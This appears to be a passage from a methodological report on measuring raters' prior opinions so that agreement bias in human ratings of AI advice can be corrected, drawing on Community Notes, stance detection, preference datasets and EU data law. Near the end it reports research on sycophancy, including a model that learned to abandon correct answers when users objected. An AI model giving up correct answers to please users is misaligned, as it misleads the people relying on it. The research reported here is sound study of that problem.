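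A heavier penalty on quality favours solutions in which quality is unrelated to leaning. This moves the zero point back toward true neutrality, but only if the notes on the two sides are equally good on average. That assumption may be tolerable across thousands of notes on many topics. If an analyst has only the two tram memos, the assumption makes them equally good by construction, so the analyst can't use the result to find out which is better.

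Gamba and colleagues suggest outside information that could fix the zero point. Experts could judge the quality of some notes, although the experts' views would then define neutrality. Analysts could also use direct signs of quality, such as whether a note cites its sources, because shifting the leanings doesn't change these signs. A platform could instead publish only notes that people on both sides rate highly. Such notes have leanings near zero, so their estimated quality hardly depends on where neutral is. This approach suits fact-checks better than policy advice, because a memo that recommends a tram line necessarily takes a side.

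For ratings of AI advice, the most direct way to correct a wrong zero point is to ask some of the raters for their priors. A wrong zero point, like a prediction that is off by a constant c, doesn't affect the slope b but changes the gap by 2·b·c. The analyst therefore needs only the panel's mean prior, which can be estimated from this validation sample.

The question has to be about the tram line, because other measures of opinion have their own zero points. *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025) compared how Americans describe their own ideology with how far they agree with particular policies. The two measures were strongly consistent, but the policy answers placed people closer to the centre and further to the left than their self-descriptions did. A panel that looks balanced by its self-descriptions could therefore still lean one way on policy.

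### Tests of the inferred leanings

Even with the zero point settled, the estimated leanings may be inaccurate. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew every rater's true leaning and every note's true quality. They generated the ratings from the model that the algorithm assumes, which should have made its task easier.

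The algorithm did very well when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. It missed only 1.3 percent of the notes that deserved publication, and 7 percent of those it published were undeserving. Results were much worse with a realistic pattern of votes, in which 10,750 raters supplied less than 1 percent of the possible ratings of 20,000 notes. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm generally missed about 40 percent or more of the deserving notes. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 percent of those it published were undeserving.

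Truong and colleagues conclude that the algorithm generally fails to recover the leanings and qualities accurately. But their error rates depend on a cutoff, and a small error in estimated quality can put a note on the wrong side of it. In the condition with no polarisation, published notes were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. The error rates also measure decisions about notes, so they are indirect evidence about raters. They show most clearly that results from a complete table of ratings are a poor guide to results from a sparse one.

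Other data from X can show whether the leanings correspond to anything political, which simulations can't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed, and compared these estimates with the leanings of notes on the accounts' posts. In the United States, someone shown one note of each leaning could use the post authors' left-right positions to tell which was which about 82 percent of the time. A similar test across the 13 countries averaged 81 percent, ranging from 73 in Israel to 85 in Poland. The political bias of American news outlets also correlated at 0.74 with the inferred leanings of the contributors who cited them.

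These checks are good evidence that the main dimension is political, but weaker evidence about individual raters, because they compare a note's leaning with the politics of the person whose post it corrects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also inferred people's politics from whom they follow, since X releases no information on contributors' politics. Wojcik and colleagues did ask people which party they supported, but their surveys excluded Birdwatch contributors. The surveys show that Democrats and Republicans both tended to find the selected notes helpful, but they don't show that the algorithm placed individual contributors correctly.

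Allen, Martel and Rand found that partisanship strongly predicted how contributors rated notes during the American pilot, and that contributors were more inclined to challenge posts from the other side. None of these studies compares contributors' inferred leanings with the party they say they support. A developer could easily do this by asking a sample of its own raters.

### From a general leaning to a particular question

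Someone's general politics may still be a poor measure of their prior about a tram line. Members of the same party may disagree about the line because some drive and others take the bus, or because they live on different streets. Community Notes assigns each rater a single leaning and uses it for every topic. Wojcik and colleagues chose this design when they had little data and a second dimension hardly improved the predictions.

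With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that it does help. They fitted models with different numbers of leanings per rater and used them to predict ratings they had held back. With no leanings, the typical error was 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.309 with one leaning and 0.290 with two, and a third reduced it by less than 0.001. They interpret the main leaning as left against right and the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets.

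The test on held-back ratings is necessary because a second dimension can look important when it isn't. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, the two dimensions still shared the variation about equally, but they no longer improved the predictions. Developers who add dimensions to describe their own raters should use the same test.

They also tested whether raters' leanings carry over to topics not used to estimate them. They estimated each rater's leanings from eight topics, leaving out COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They then used half of the ratings on those two topics to estimate the notes' leanings, and predicted the other half. The table gives the typical errors.

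| Topic left out | No leanings | One leaning | Two leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 0.384 | 0.335 | 0.271 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.383 | 0.352 | 0.282 |

Votes on unrelated topics contain information about a rater's view on a new one. But the second dimension of raters' leanings contributed more than the main one on both topics, so a developer using a single political scale would have missed over half of the available improvement. Andreou and Sirivianos chose the topics that depended most on the second dimension, so the advantage would probably be smaller elsewhere. They also caution that the dimension that carried over may not be the one they interpret as trust in institutions.

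A voting record can look one-dimensional because of what people could vote on. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research on legislatures where strong party divisions make votes fall along a single dimension, even though members differ on several underlying issues. Raters who have seen only memos on abortion and gun control would leave a similar record, from which we could infer little about their views on trams.

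The safest way to use a general leaning is to convert it into a tram prior. The analyst asks a validation sample for their opinion of the tram line, regresses the answers on the inferred leanings, and uses the regression to predict everyone else's prior. This sets both the scale and the zero point, and it leaves only Berkson error as long as the prediction errors are unrelated to the ratings. Without this step, a developer who uses two leanings has to find two zero points, because Gamba and colleagues' result applies to each dimension.

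### What people choose to vote on, and why

Community Notes contributors choose what to rate. According to Wojcik and colleagues, most early ratings were on notes that people came across while using Twitter, so those ratings depended on whom each person followed. Wojcik and colleagues also cite research in which contributors tended to rate content from the other political side rather than their own.

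Selective voting can make a neutral person look partisan. Suppose a lenient rater with no political leaning happens to see only notes with a leaning of +1, and scores them all higher than their quality deserves. Either leniency or a positive leaning could explain those scores. Because X's penalty on leniency is five times its penalty on leanings, the best-fitting solution assigns five sixths of the excess to a leaning that the rater doesn't have.

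Letting raters choose what to rate does the most harm when they favor their own side. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm missed more notes that deserved publication and published more that didn't when raters mostly chose notes from their own side. Both errors became less common when raters mostly chose notes from the other side. Unlike X, a developer can assign memos at random and give every rater some from each side.

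People may also vote for reasons other than belief. Contributors to Community Notes can't write notes until at least five of their ratings have matched a note's eventual status, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe. The version of the algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues published also ignored raters whose early votes matched the provisional result less than two thirds of the time. A contributor who wants influence therefore has a reason to predict how others will rate.

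Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied 4,367 contributors before and after Community Notes replaced simple majority voting with its current algorithm, which rewards agreement between opposing sides. Contributors' estimated positions became less polarised. A scoring rule seems unlikely to have made people's politics more moderate, so they may have changed how they voted while believing much the same things. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Still, a developer that pays raters for agreeing with each other should expect their votes to hide some of their disagreement.

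Votes can also depend on whether a note is already displayed. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) used past ratings to sort raters by how similar their views were to those of each note's author. Once X displayed a note, raters with similar views gave it more support and raters with different views gave it more negative ratings. About 30 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Some raters were probably trying to keep a note up or take it down, so the same belief can produce a stronger vote when more depends on it. Votes on a public leaderboard of AI systems might therefore make people's priors look stronger than votes that nobody sees would.

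When the past votes are on AI output, the AI may have influenced them. If a pro-tram memo persuades a rater halfway through, they will probably score it highly, and the record will then suggest that they supported the tram all along. This isn't an error if the new opinion lasts, because a prior is whatever the rater believes before seeing the *next* piece of advice, but if the opinion fades, the record overstates their support. A model that argues mostly for one side could also move the whole panel in the same direction, and votes alone can't reveal a shift that everyone shares. Truong and colleagues mention recent moves to have language models help people write notes, so even Community Notes is more exposed to this problem than it was.

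### Explaining votes with votes

An analyst who wants to know how much beliefs affect ratings can't safely infer the beliefs from those same ratings. Scholars of the US Supreme Court faced this problem when they tried to show that justices vote according to their ideology. If they classified a justice as liberal because she voted for liberal outcomes, they couldn't then use her liberalism to explain those votes.

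Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover avoided this circularity in 1989 by leaving votes out of their measure. They analysed editorials published about each nominee between the nomination and the Senate's decision in four newspapers, two liberal and two conservative. Their scores run from −1 for the most conservative to +1 for the most liberal. The scores had a correlation of about 0.80 with the judges' later votes in civil liberties cases. Because the scores didn't come from those votes, the correlation is evidence that ideology predicts votes.

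The same circularity can make an agreement effect appear where none exists. Suppose agreement has no influence on ratings, so every score is the memo's quality plus chance. Each rater scores ten one-sided memos. For each memo, the analyst works out how far the score favoured the tram, then averages the ten results to get the rater's leaning. Some raters will look like supporters by chance. If the analyst then regresses the results for any one of those memos on the leanings, the slope will be 1 on average, because the chance variation that raised one score also raised the average. An exact measure of leaning would also give a slope of 1 if the agreement effect were real.

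The usual remedy is to estimate the leaning only from votes on other items. In the example with no agreement effect, the slope then falls to 0. When the real effect is 0.8 and the leaning is estimated from ten other memos, the slope is 0.51, because noise in the measure shrinks it. The analyst can estimate the measure's reliability by splitting each rater's other votes into random halves, and then correct for the shrinkage. Including the vote on the item itself matters less as the record grows, since one vote in 200 barely changes an average, but leaving it out takes almost no effort.

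Chuai and colleagues' result may be slightly circular in this way. They described each rater with 200 numbers instead of one and fitted those numbers without a penalty, apparently to all the ratings, including those made after a note was displayed. A rater who voted against a displayed note could then look less similar to its author partly because of that vote. Andreou and Sirivianos's test is much less exposed to this problem because it estimated raters' leanings without any votes on the topics it predicted.

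Leaving out the votes in question only partly solves the problem, because people bring the same habits to every vote. Suppose a rater dislikes a confident tone, and memos against public transport usually have one. The rater will mark down the earlier memos against public transport and then the memo against the tram, and will look like a supporter of public transport throughout. This is differential error, and adding votes on other memos will not remove it. Dropping every vote on transport protects better against circularity than dropping one memo, but it also removes the votes most likely to reveal a view on trams.

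The newspaper editorials Segal and Cover used were less exposed to shared habits because they were a different kind of evidence from votes, and people other than the justices had written them. Newspapers don't publish editorials about people who rate AI advice, but many raters have written about politics or transport themselves.

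## Reading priors from what raters have written

A rater's complaint about the tram on a neighbourhood forum is more direct evidence of their prior than their voting record. As with old votes, analysts can read such posts without asking the rater anything, and a stance classifier can label thousands of them with little effort. But each label describes the stance of a text, which may differ from what its author believes.

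### From old posts to a prior

The analyst first collects what each rater wrote before the task, leaving out anything written after the rater saw AI advice on the topic, and then picks the passages that bear on the question. A keyword search for "tram" would miss a complaint about "the new line to the hospital", so it helps to have a language model judge relevance as well. *PolitiSky24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh et al., 2025) used retrieval and a language model to label 16,044 stances of users of the social network Bluesky. For each label, the model's output also includes an explanation and the supporting passages, so a person can check the label without rereading the whole record.

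The analyst then has the classifier label each passage and combines the labels. In the earlier example of two-way priors, 75 percent of raters are in favour and the classifier labels 80 percent of each side correctly. One "for" label multiplies the odds that a rater is in favour by four (0.8 / 0.2), raising them from 3:1 to 12:1. These odds give the same estimated prior as before, +0.85, and the true prior varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.53.

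Five "for" labels would raise the odds to 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 to 1 if the classifier's mistakes were independent. They seldom are. Five posts from one evening's argument may repeat the same sarcastic phrase, and the classifier may misread it every time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, average the evidence instead of adding it up:

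score for a stance = Σ (relevance × log probability of the stance) / Σ relevance

Relevance runs from 0 to 1, so off-topic passages hardly count. Averaging gives five equally relevant "for" posts the same weight as one, so the odds stay at 12 to 1. That is too cautious if the posts come from five different months. Zhao and colleagues multiply the average by a coefficient fitted on people whose stances they know. An analyst could do the same with a validation sample and let the coefficient depend on the number of posts. The result is a calibrated prediction, so the remaining error is Berkson error.

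Running the model several times is a poor way to measure uncertainty. When Zhao and colleagues drew four answers per case from Gemini 3.7 Flash, the four contained only 1.29 different stances on average. In about two thirds of cases, none of the four was right.

### What people write and what they believe

Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* that a stance is generally a public statement, while an attitude is a private evaluation. The two are related but can differ. A prior is closer to an attitude, because it can affect a rating without anyone else knowing about it.

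The most common difficulty is that people's writing often doesn't reveal their stance. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) examines 798 Reddit posts about data centres, which cause local disputes much as tram lines do. A language model classified 57 percent of the posts as taking no stance, 31 percent as against and 12 percent as in favour. Many people also write very little. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) uses posts from a political forum with 408 members, of whom 19 percent posted only once while one posted 6,885 times. *TwiUSD* (2025), a dataset of 16,211 Twitter users, has only about three tweets per user. Its annotators also considered the stances of the accounts each person followed, because the person's own tweets often weren't enough to determine their stance.

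Raters who have written nothing relevant may still have views. If 40 percent of the tram panel are silent but hold the same views as everyone else, recording them all as 0 lowers the mean prior from +0.5 to +0.3. The corrected gap would then be 0.68 instead of 1.0, even with the right value of b. Giving silent raters the average prior of those who wrote would correct the error in this example, but people who never post about the tram may well care less about it. The validation sample should include some silent raters.

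Quotation and irony cause a different kind of error, in which the classifier attributes a real stance to the wrong person or reverses it. A supporter may paste an opponent's argument to answer it. Someone who opposes the line may use a positive word ironically, as in "Wonderful, three more years of roadworks." A reply such as "exactly" can support either side, depending on the message before it. Keeping the thread and marking who wrote each part should prevent many of these mistakes.

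People also write for an audience, so their posts may not reflect their own views. In the data centre discussions, posts against drew on average more than three times as many comments as posts in favour, and also more upvotes. Someone who enjoys attention might learn to post complaints, and a consultant might argue for a tram because a client is paying. Collecting more posts of the same kind won't correct this, because the same audience or client influenced them all. If the rater expects the same people to see the ratings, wanting to please them could affect both the posts and the scores, which would make the error differential.

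The strength of a prior is harder to infer from someone's writing than its direction. Angry language may reflect temperament, and frequent posting may reflect free time. For-or-against labels don't measure strength, and a classifier's confidence mostly depends on how clear the text is. A 95 percent probability of "for" therefore doesn't mean that the writer holds the belief more firmly than someone whose text scored 70 percent.

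### Accuracy on single texts

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two sets of texts that people had labelled as for, against or neutral on a topic. VAST contains 3,006 pairs of an English text and a topic, and some of the topics also occur in its training data. ZS-CSD contains 2,584 messages from Chinese conversations, all on topics that are absent from its training data. None of the five models was trained specifically for the task. One of them, Jev, is designed to choose from fixed options, and the other four are general-purpose language models.

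| Model | Correct on VAST | Correct on ZS-CSD | "For" and "against" confused on ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | 35 messages |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | 101 |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% | 373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% | 462 |

The last column matters most for priors. GPT-5.6 got about a quarter of the Chinese messages wrong, but nearly all of its mistakes involved the neutral label. It confused the two sides in only 1.4 percent of messages, compared with 18 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash. Recording a supporter as an opponent shifts the measured prior by 2 units, twice as much as recording them as neutral, so two classifiers with similar accuracy could distort the prior by quite different amounts.

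Performance on VAST seems to have levelled off. A much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained on VAST's own examples scored 79.3 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.6. One plausible explanation is that many of the remaining texts are so ambiguous that even careful readers would disagree about them. The general-purpose models ran with their reasoning switched off and might do better with it on. Labelling all 3,006 texts with GPT-5.6 cost only $3.90.

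The wording of the topic matters too. On the Chinese conversations, every model did better when the topic was a short phrase than when it was a full claim. GPT-5.6's average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 78 for phrases and 71 for claims. It may be easier to classify posts for their stance on "the tram line" than on "the tram line will pay for itself".

These figures measure whether a model reads a text as human annotators do, but both could be wrong about the author. A model with a perfect score on VAST would still make every error that comes from authors not stating their views or writing for an audience.

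### Texts that only hint at a view

Models are much less accurate at identifying a person's view when it is expressed indirectly. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scored texts on seven features that make a stance hard to infer, including whether the text mentions the topic, whether it uses irony, and whether the reader needs background knowledge or earlier messages. Among texts that held a stance, accuracy was 75.5 percent for the most direct, 60.5 percent for the middle group and 32.3 percent for the least direct, which is about what random guessing among three labels would achieve. The least direct group had only 131 texts, and the models tested were older, with GPT-4o the strongest.

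When the models mislabelled fairly direct texts, they tended to label them as opposing, and when they mislabelled indirect ones, they tended to label them as having no stance. In the hardest group of tweets, GPT-4o-mini labelled 68 of 87 opposing tweets as having no stance. GPT-4o wrongly labelled fewer texts as opposing than GPT-4o-mini did, but it chose "no stance" even more often on indirect tweets. In the tram city, missed stances would pull the mean prior toward zero and make people who write indirectly look like moderates.

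But "no stance" was often the right answer. In VAST, human labelers found no stance in 250 of the 288 least direct texts. A model prompted to find hidden opinions will therefore also invent some. Niu and Zhang tried 15 ways of improving the labels on the hardest tweets, including worked examples, Wikipedia searches and debates between several copies of a model. None beat the plain instruction, which produced the right label 58.3 percent of the time. They suggest that the missing information is often in the conversation or in the author's other statements, which is a good reason to read more than one text per rater.

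### From single texts to whole authors

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much reading more of a person's texts helps an LLM guess their party. They used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had said they were Republicans or Democrats, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users. GPT-4o guessed the writer's party from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Random guessing would give an F1 score of 0.5. For single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. When Lee and colleagues combined its guesses about each person's political writing, the scores rose to 0.75 on Debate.org and 0.83 on Reddit.

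Taking a vote among only the texts the model was most confident about usually worked best. Scores for single texts exceeded 0.8 in the highest confidence group and were close to chance in the lowest. This is a reason to give one clear post about the tram far more weight than a dozen vague ones.

The Reddit result probably overstates how well this would work for ordinary raters. Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular with other members of a partisan community, which favours clear partisans. The task was also to identify a party, which is a rough guide to views on a tram, whether it is inferred from comments or from past votes.

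Predicting someone's view on a question they may never have written about is harder. Zhao and colleagues gave models the earlier comments of 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked them to predict each person's position in a new discussion. Each discussion had about six possible positions, so random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right 28 percent of the time, and the best consensus method with Gemini 3.7 Flash was right about 27 percent of the time. Reading each old comment explicitly for evidence raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 score only from 19.3 to 21.8 out of 100. Predicting for or against would be easier than choosing among six positions, but these results give reason to doubt a tram prior estimated from posts about other things.

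### Errors that depend on who is writing

Classifiers may also be less accurate on some people's writing than on others'. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) compared how often five older models recognised a stance in tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. Each model's average difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points. Some of this may be due to chance, since there were only 339 tweets in each dialect, or to mislabelling, since a program assigned the dialects.

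Writing complexity made more difference, with averages of 7 to 20 points. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written texts than in complex ones, and for Mistral, a small open model, the gap reached 40 points. If a classifier treated tram posts the same way, it would mistake opponents who write plainly for supporters. If these opponents also disliked densely written memos, the error would be differential, meaning correlated with the ratings.

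A brief search found no test of whether classifiers make more mistakes about authors on the left or on the right. The available results don't suggest that current models are consistently better at identifying one side of a question. On VAST, GPT-5.6 was somewhat better at identifying opposition than support, but the reverse was true on the Chinese conversations. An analyst should therefore check accuracy separately for supporters and opponents, and for groups that write differently, before using the labels on a new panel.

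### When the rater also wrote the prompt

Some raters reveal their prior in the prompt. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, people type a question, read two answers and vote for the better one. Someone might type, "I think the tram is a waste of money. Should the city build it?" The first sentence gives an opinion on the right topic and is only seconds old, so the analyst needn't worry that the opinion has changed. Only the first message is safe to use, because later ones may reflect the AI's answers.

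Suppose the two answers have qualities q₁ and q₂ and take sides s₁ and s₂. A simple model of the vote is

log-odds of choosing answer 1 = (q₁ − q₂) + b·p·(s₁ − s₂)

with quality and b on the log-odds scale. If both answers take the same side, the last term is zero and the vote contains no information about b. This could happen often, since two sycophantic models will both side with whoever is asking. The analyst learns most from prompts on which the answers disagree.

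This rater has put an opinion on record without being asked. Participants in Falk and Zimmermann's pea experiment who wrote down an estimate also put a view on record, and they stuck too closely to it afterwards. Reading the prior from the prompt therefore avoids asking a question but may not avoid reactivity. That may not matter to a developer who wants to know how people vote after stating a view, because the commitment is part of the situation being studied. It matters if the developer applies the same b to raters who scored a memo without typing anything, because b could be too large for them. People who volunteer an opinion probably also hold it more firmly than people who just ask a question.

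### Agreement in three preference datasets

Researchers have studied this kind of agreement mainly to find out why chatbots are sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between pairs of answers. They labelled features of the answers, fitted a regression to the choices, and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. Many later papers cite this as evidence that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

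Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the question with a more detailed grading method and two additional datasets. A language model finds the claims in a user's message. For each claim, it records how well the evidence supports the claim, how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then rates the response to each claim on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), with a neutral response in the middle.

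The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. The votes in Chatbot Arena come from people using the site. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the part of a user and chose the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The table compares the preferred answer with the rejected one, and the last column leaves out ties.

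| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than not, though only slightly more often in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that agreeing is often right. When a user's factual claim was valid, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the tram equation, part of that advantage would count as quality, q, because an answer that accepts a true claim is better than one that disputes it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that annotators reward flattery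 everywhere.

Their method of separating quality from agreement requires knowing whether the user is right, and they note that it doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values. The closest cases to policy advice are moral and interpersonal claims that the grader marked as contested, meaning that reasonable people disagree. On these claims, the more agreeable answer led by 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in HH-RLHF and 3.3 in Community Alignment, compared with 8.6, 10.6 and 1.5 overall. The prior-agreement effect may therefore be stronger on questions without a right answer than the overall results suggest.

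Firm views also seem to matter. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer led by 18.8 points when a claim was contested and the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and by 6.0 when the user gave mixed signals. HH-RLHF had a similar pattern (19.5 and 11.7), but Community Alignment had the reverse (6.2 and 11.6). The researchers suggest that the results may differ because the datasets used different groups of annotators and different instructions.

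The grading is noisy. Any two of the three language models agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54 to 61 percent of cases. By each model's grades, people still preferred the more agreeable answer in every dataset. Random grading mistakes would make the preference look weaker than it is. If the grader picked the wrong answer as more agreeable in a fifth of untied pairs, a true win rate of 65 percent would appear as 59 percent.

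The method also measures agreement with each claim a user makes, which isn't quite the same as agreement with the user's prior. Someone may correctly state what the tram will cost without being for or against the tram. In HH-RLHF, a crowdworker playing a user may have typed an opinion they don't hold. To estimate b, an analyst would have to label the user's stance on the recommendation itself and confirm that the person who wrote the prompt also cast the vote.

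A dataset can also teach a model to agree with users even when no example visibly rewards agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model OLMo-3-7B abandoned 12 percent of its correct factual answers when a user objected, and 32 percent after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded giving in. The preferred answers had often come from a more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, and OLMo-3-7B learned the habit from them. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of training on a dataset just by grading its examples one at a time. The result doesn't reveal anything about raters' priors, because the pairs didn't come from human votes.

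### Consent and European law

Inferring a rater's politics has legal consequences that asking for a score doesn't. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A view on a tram line could well count as a political opinion, particularly if the line is an issue in a local election.

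The ban can cover opinions that people never stated. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner was processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The same reasoning would apply to a political opinion that a model deduces from old posts. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a developer isn't exempt because its classifier is often wrong.

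Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might cover a public post against the tram, but it fits much less well when a model infers someone's politics from posts about other subjects. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often do this from discussions of religion, science or health, so avoiding political topics offers limited protection. The law also has an exception for research, subject to further EU or national rules and safeguards. Explicit consent is the clearest route for most developers, but it has to be specific and freely given, and a rater who depends on a platform for income may not feel free to refuse.

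Asking for consent can bring back the problem the design was meant to avoid. If the developer tells raters that it will search their old posts for their views on public transport, it raises the topic just as a question would. Raters may also try to look impartial, delete posts or turn down the task. A general notice at sign-up, weeks before any rating, would be less likely to affect a particular score, but the developer must still explain clearly in that notice that it will infer political opinions.

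Another option is to ask for consent after the rating and collect the old posts only from people who agree. The scores would then come from raters who hadn't thought about the analysis. The posts were written before the memo, so it couldn't have influenced them, whereas it could influence answers to a question asked afterwards. The memo could still affect who agrees, for instance if raters who disliked it are more likely to refuse. The developer can check for this by comparing the scores of people who agreed and people who refused, if the raters have allowed it to keep their scores. The analyst will have no text from people who refuse or from the many people who have never written about the question.

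## Estimating priors from matched proxy raters

When a rater has left no usable votes or writing, researchers can ask people who resemble the rater. If one of the tram raters is a 40-year-old nurse from the northern suburbs, they could ask other nurses of about her age in the same suburbs about the tram line and use their answers to estimate her prior. These proxies never rate a memo and the nurse never answers the question, so it can't change the score she gives. Researchers need only her traits, which she can supply at sign-up or after the rating.

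An evaluator may disagree with all of her proxies, but this needn't bias the estimate of the agreement effect, b, as long as the analyst averages over enough of them.

### One proxy or the average of many

The analyst can pair each rater with the most similar proxy, or give everyone in a group the average answer of that group's proxies. Pairing gives a much worse estimate of b, although it looks more realistic because the priors it assigns vary as much as real ones, while an average hides all the disagreement among nurses.

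To see why, split each person's prior into the average for their group and a personal deviation from it. Let g be the share of the variance in priors that lies between groups, and set the total variance to 1. The rater's prior and the proxies' average have only the group average in common, so their covariance is g. The proxies' average also contains their own deviations, which have a variance of 1 − g for one proxy and (1 − g)/k for the average of k. As with other noisy measures, the extra variance shrinks the slope:

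estimated slope = b × g / (g + (1 − g)/k)

The table applies this to the usual tram panel, with a b of 0.8 and a mean prior of +0.5.

| Proxies per group (k) | Shrinkage factor, g = 0.2 | Corrected gap (true gap 1.0) | Shrinkage factor, g = 0.05 | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

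Suppose there are 400 raters and 400 proxies in 20 equal groups, and g is 0.2. Pairing each rater with one proxy would give a slope of 0.16, while averaging the proxies in each group would give 0.67 from the same answers. As the number of proxies averaged per group, k, grows, their deviations cancel and the classical error turns into Berkson error, which doesn't bias b.

The analyst can estimate g from the proxy survey by comparing the spread of answers within groups to the spread between groups, then divide the slope by the shrinkage factor. Proxies' answers contain random noise, but the analyst doesn't need to adjust for it separately if g is the share of the variance in their *answers*.

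Epidemiologists often assign workers the average exposure of people with the same job title or work area. As *Estimation methods with ordered exposure subject to measurement error and missingness* explains, this can bias the results less than using each worker's own noisy measurement. The same can be true of priors. Averaging twenty proxies per group shrinks b by 17 percent when g is 0.2, whereas using a rater's own answer with a reliability of 0.5 shrinks it by half.

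Estimating priors from proxy raters makes the corrected gap less precise. In the earlier example of 400 people who each rate one memo, the gap's standard error is about 0.20 with exact priors. With proxy estimates from large groups, it rises to about 0.33 when g is 0.2 and 0.61 when g is 0.05. Getting it back to 0.20 would take about 1,140 raters when g is 0.2 and 3,900 when g is 0.05.

The formula also assumes many groups. With only two groups of 20 proxies, a real difference of 0.54 between the group averages could easily appear as 0.37 or 0.71 by chance, making the estimated b about 1.2 or 0.6. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* warns against assuming that group averages always produce pure Berkson error, or that Berkson error is always harmless. In the survival models it examines, errors that workers share can substantially distort the results.

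### Closer matches and better pools

Matching on more traits raises g but leaves fewer proxies in each group. Suppose the analyst also splits the 20 groups by sex and home ownership, making 80 groups of 5. Then g rises from 0.20 to 0.25, but the shrinkage factor falls from 0.83 to 0.63.

A model that predicts priors from traits avoids most of this loss. If the analyst assumes that owning a home shifts the prior by the same amount in every suburb, the model can estimate that amount from all 400 proxies at once. The assumption will be partly wrong, so the analyst should hold out some proxies and regress their answers on the model's predictions. A slope near 1 means the predictions are calibrated. A lower slope means they vary too much and will make b look too small.

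Matching doesn't correct for differences between proxies and raters who have the same traits. Nurses who join an online survey panel may like public projects more than nurses who rate AI advice. Like any constant shift, this would leave b correct but make the corrected gap wrong. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to draw the proxies from the raters themselves. A developer with 600 raters could choose 200 at random to answer the tram question and have the other 400 rate the memos. The two groups would then differ only by chance, and the resulting error in the mean prior would typically move the gap by about 0.07.

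### How much traits reveal about opinions

In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan divided the variation in Americans' answers on high-profile political issues into three parts. A single ideological dimension accounted for about one seventh of the variation, people's idiosyncratic views for three sevenths, and instability in their answers for the rest. The shares varied a lot between types of issue, and ideology's share doubled when the researchers allowed a second dimension.

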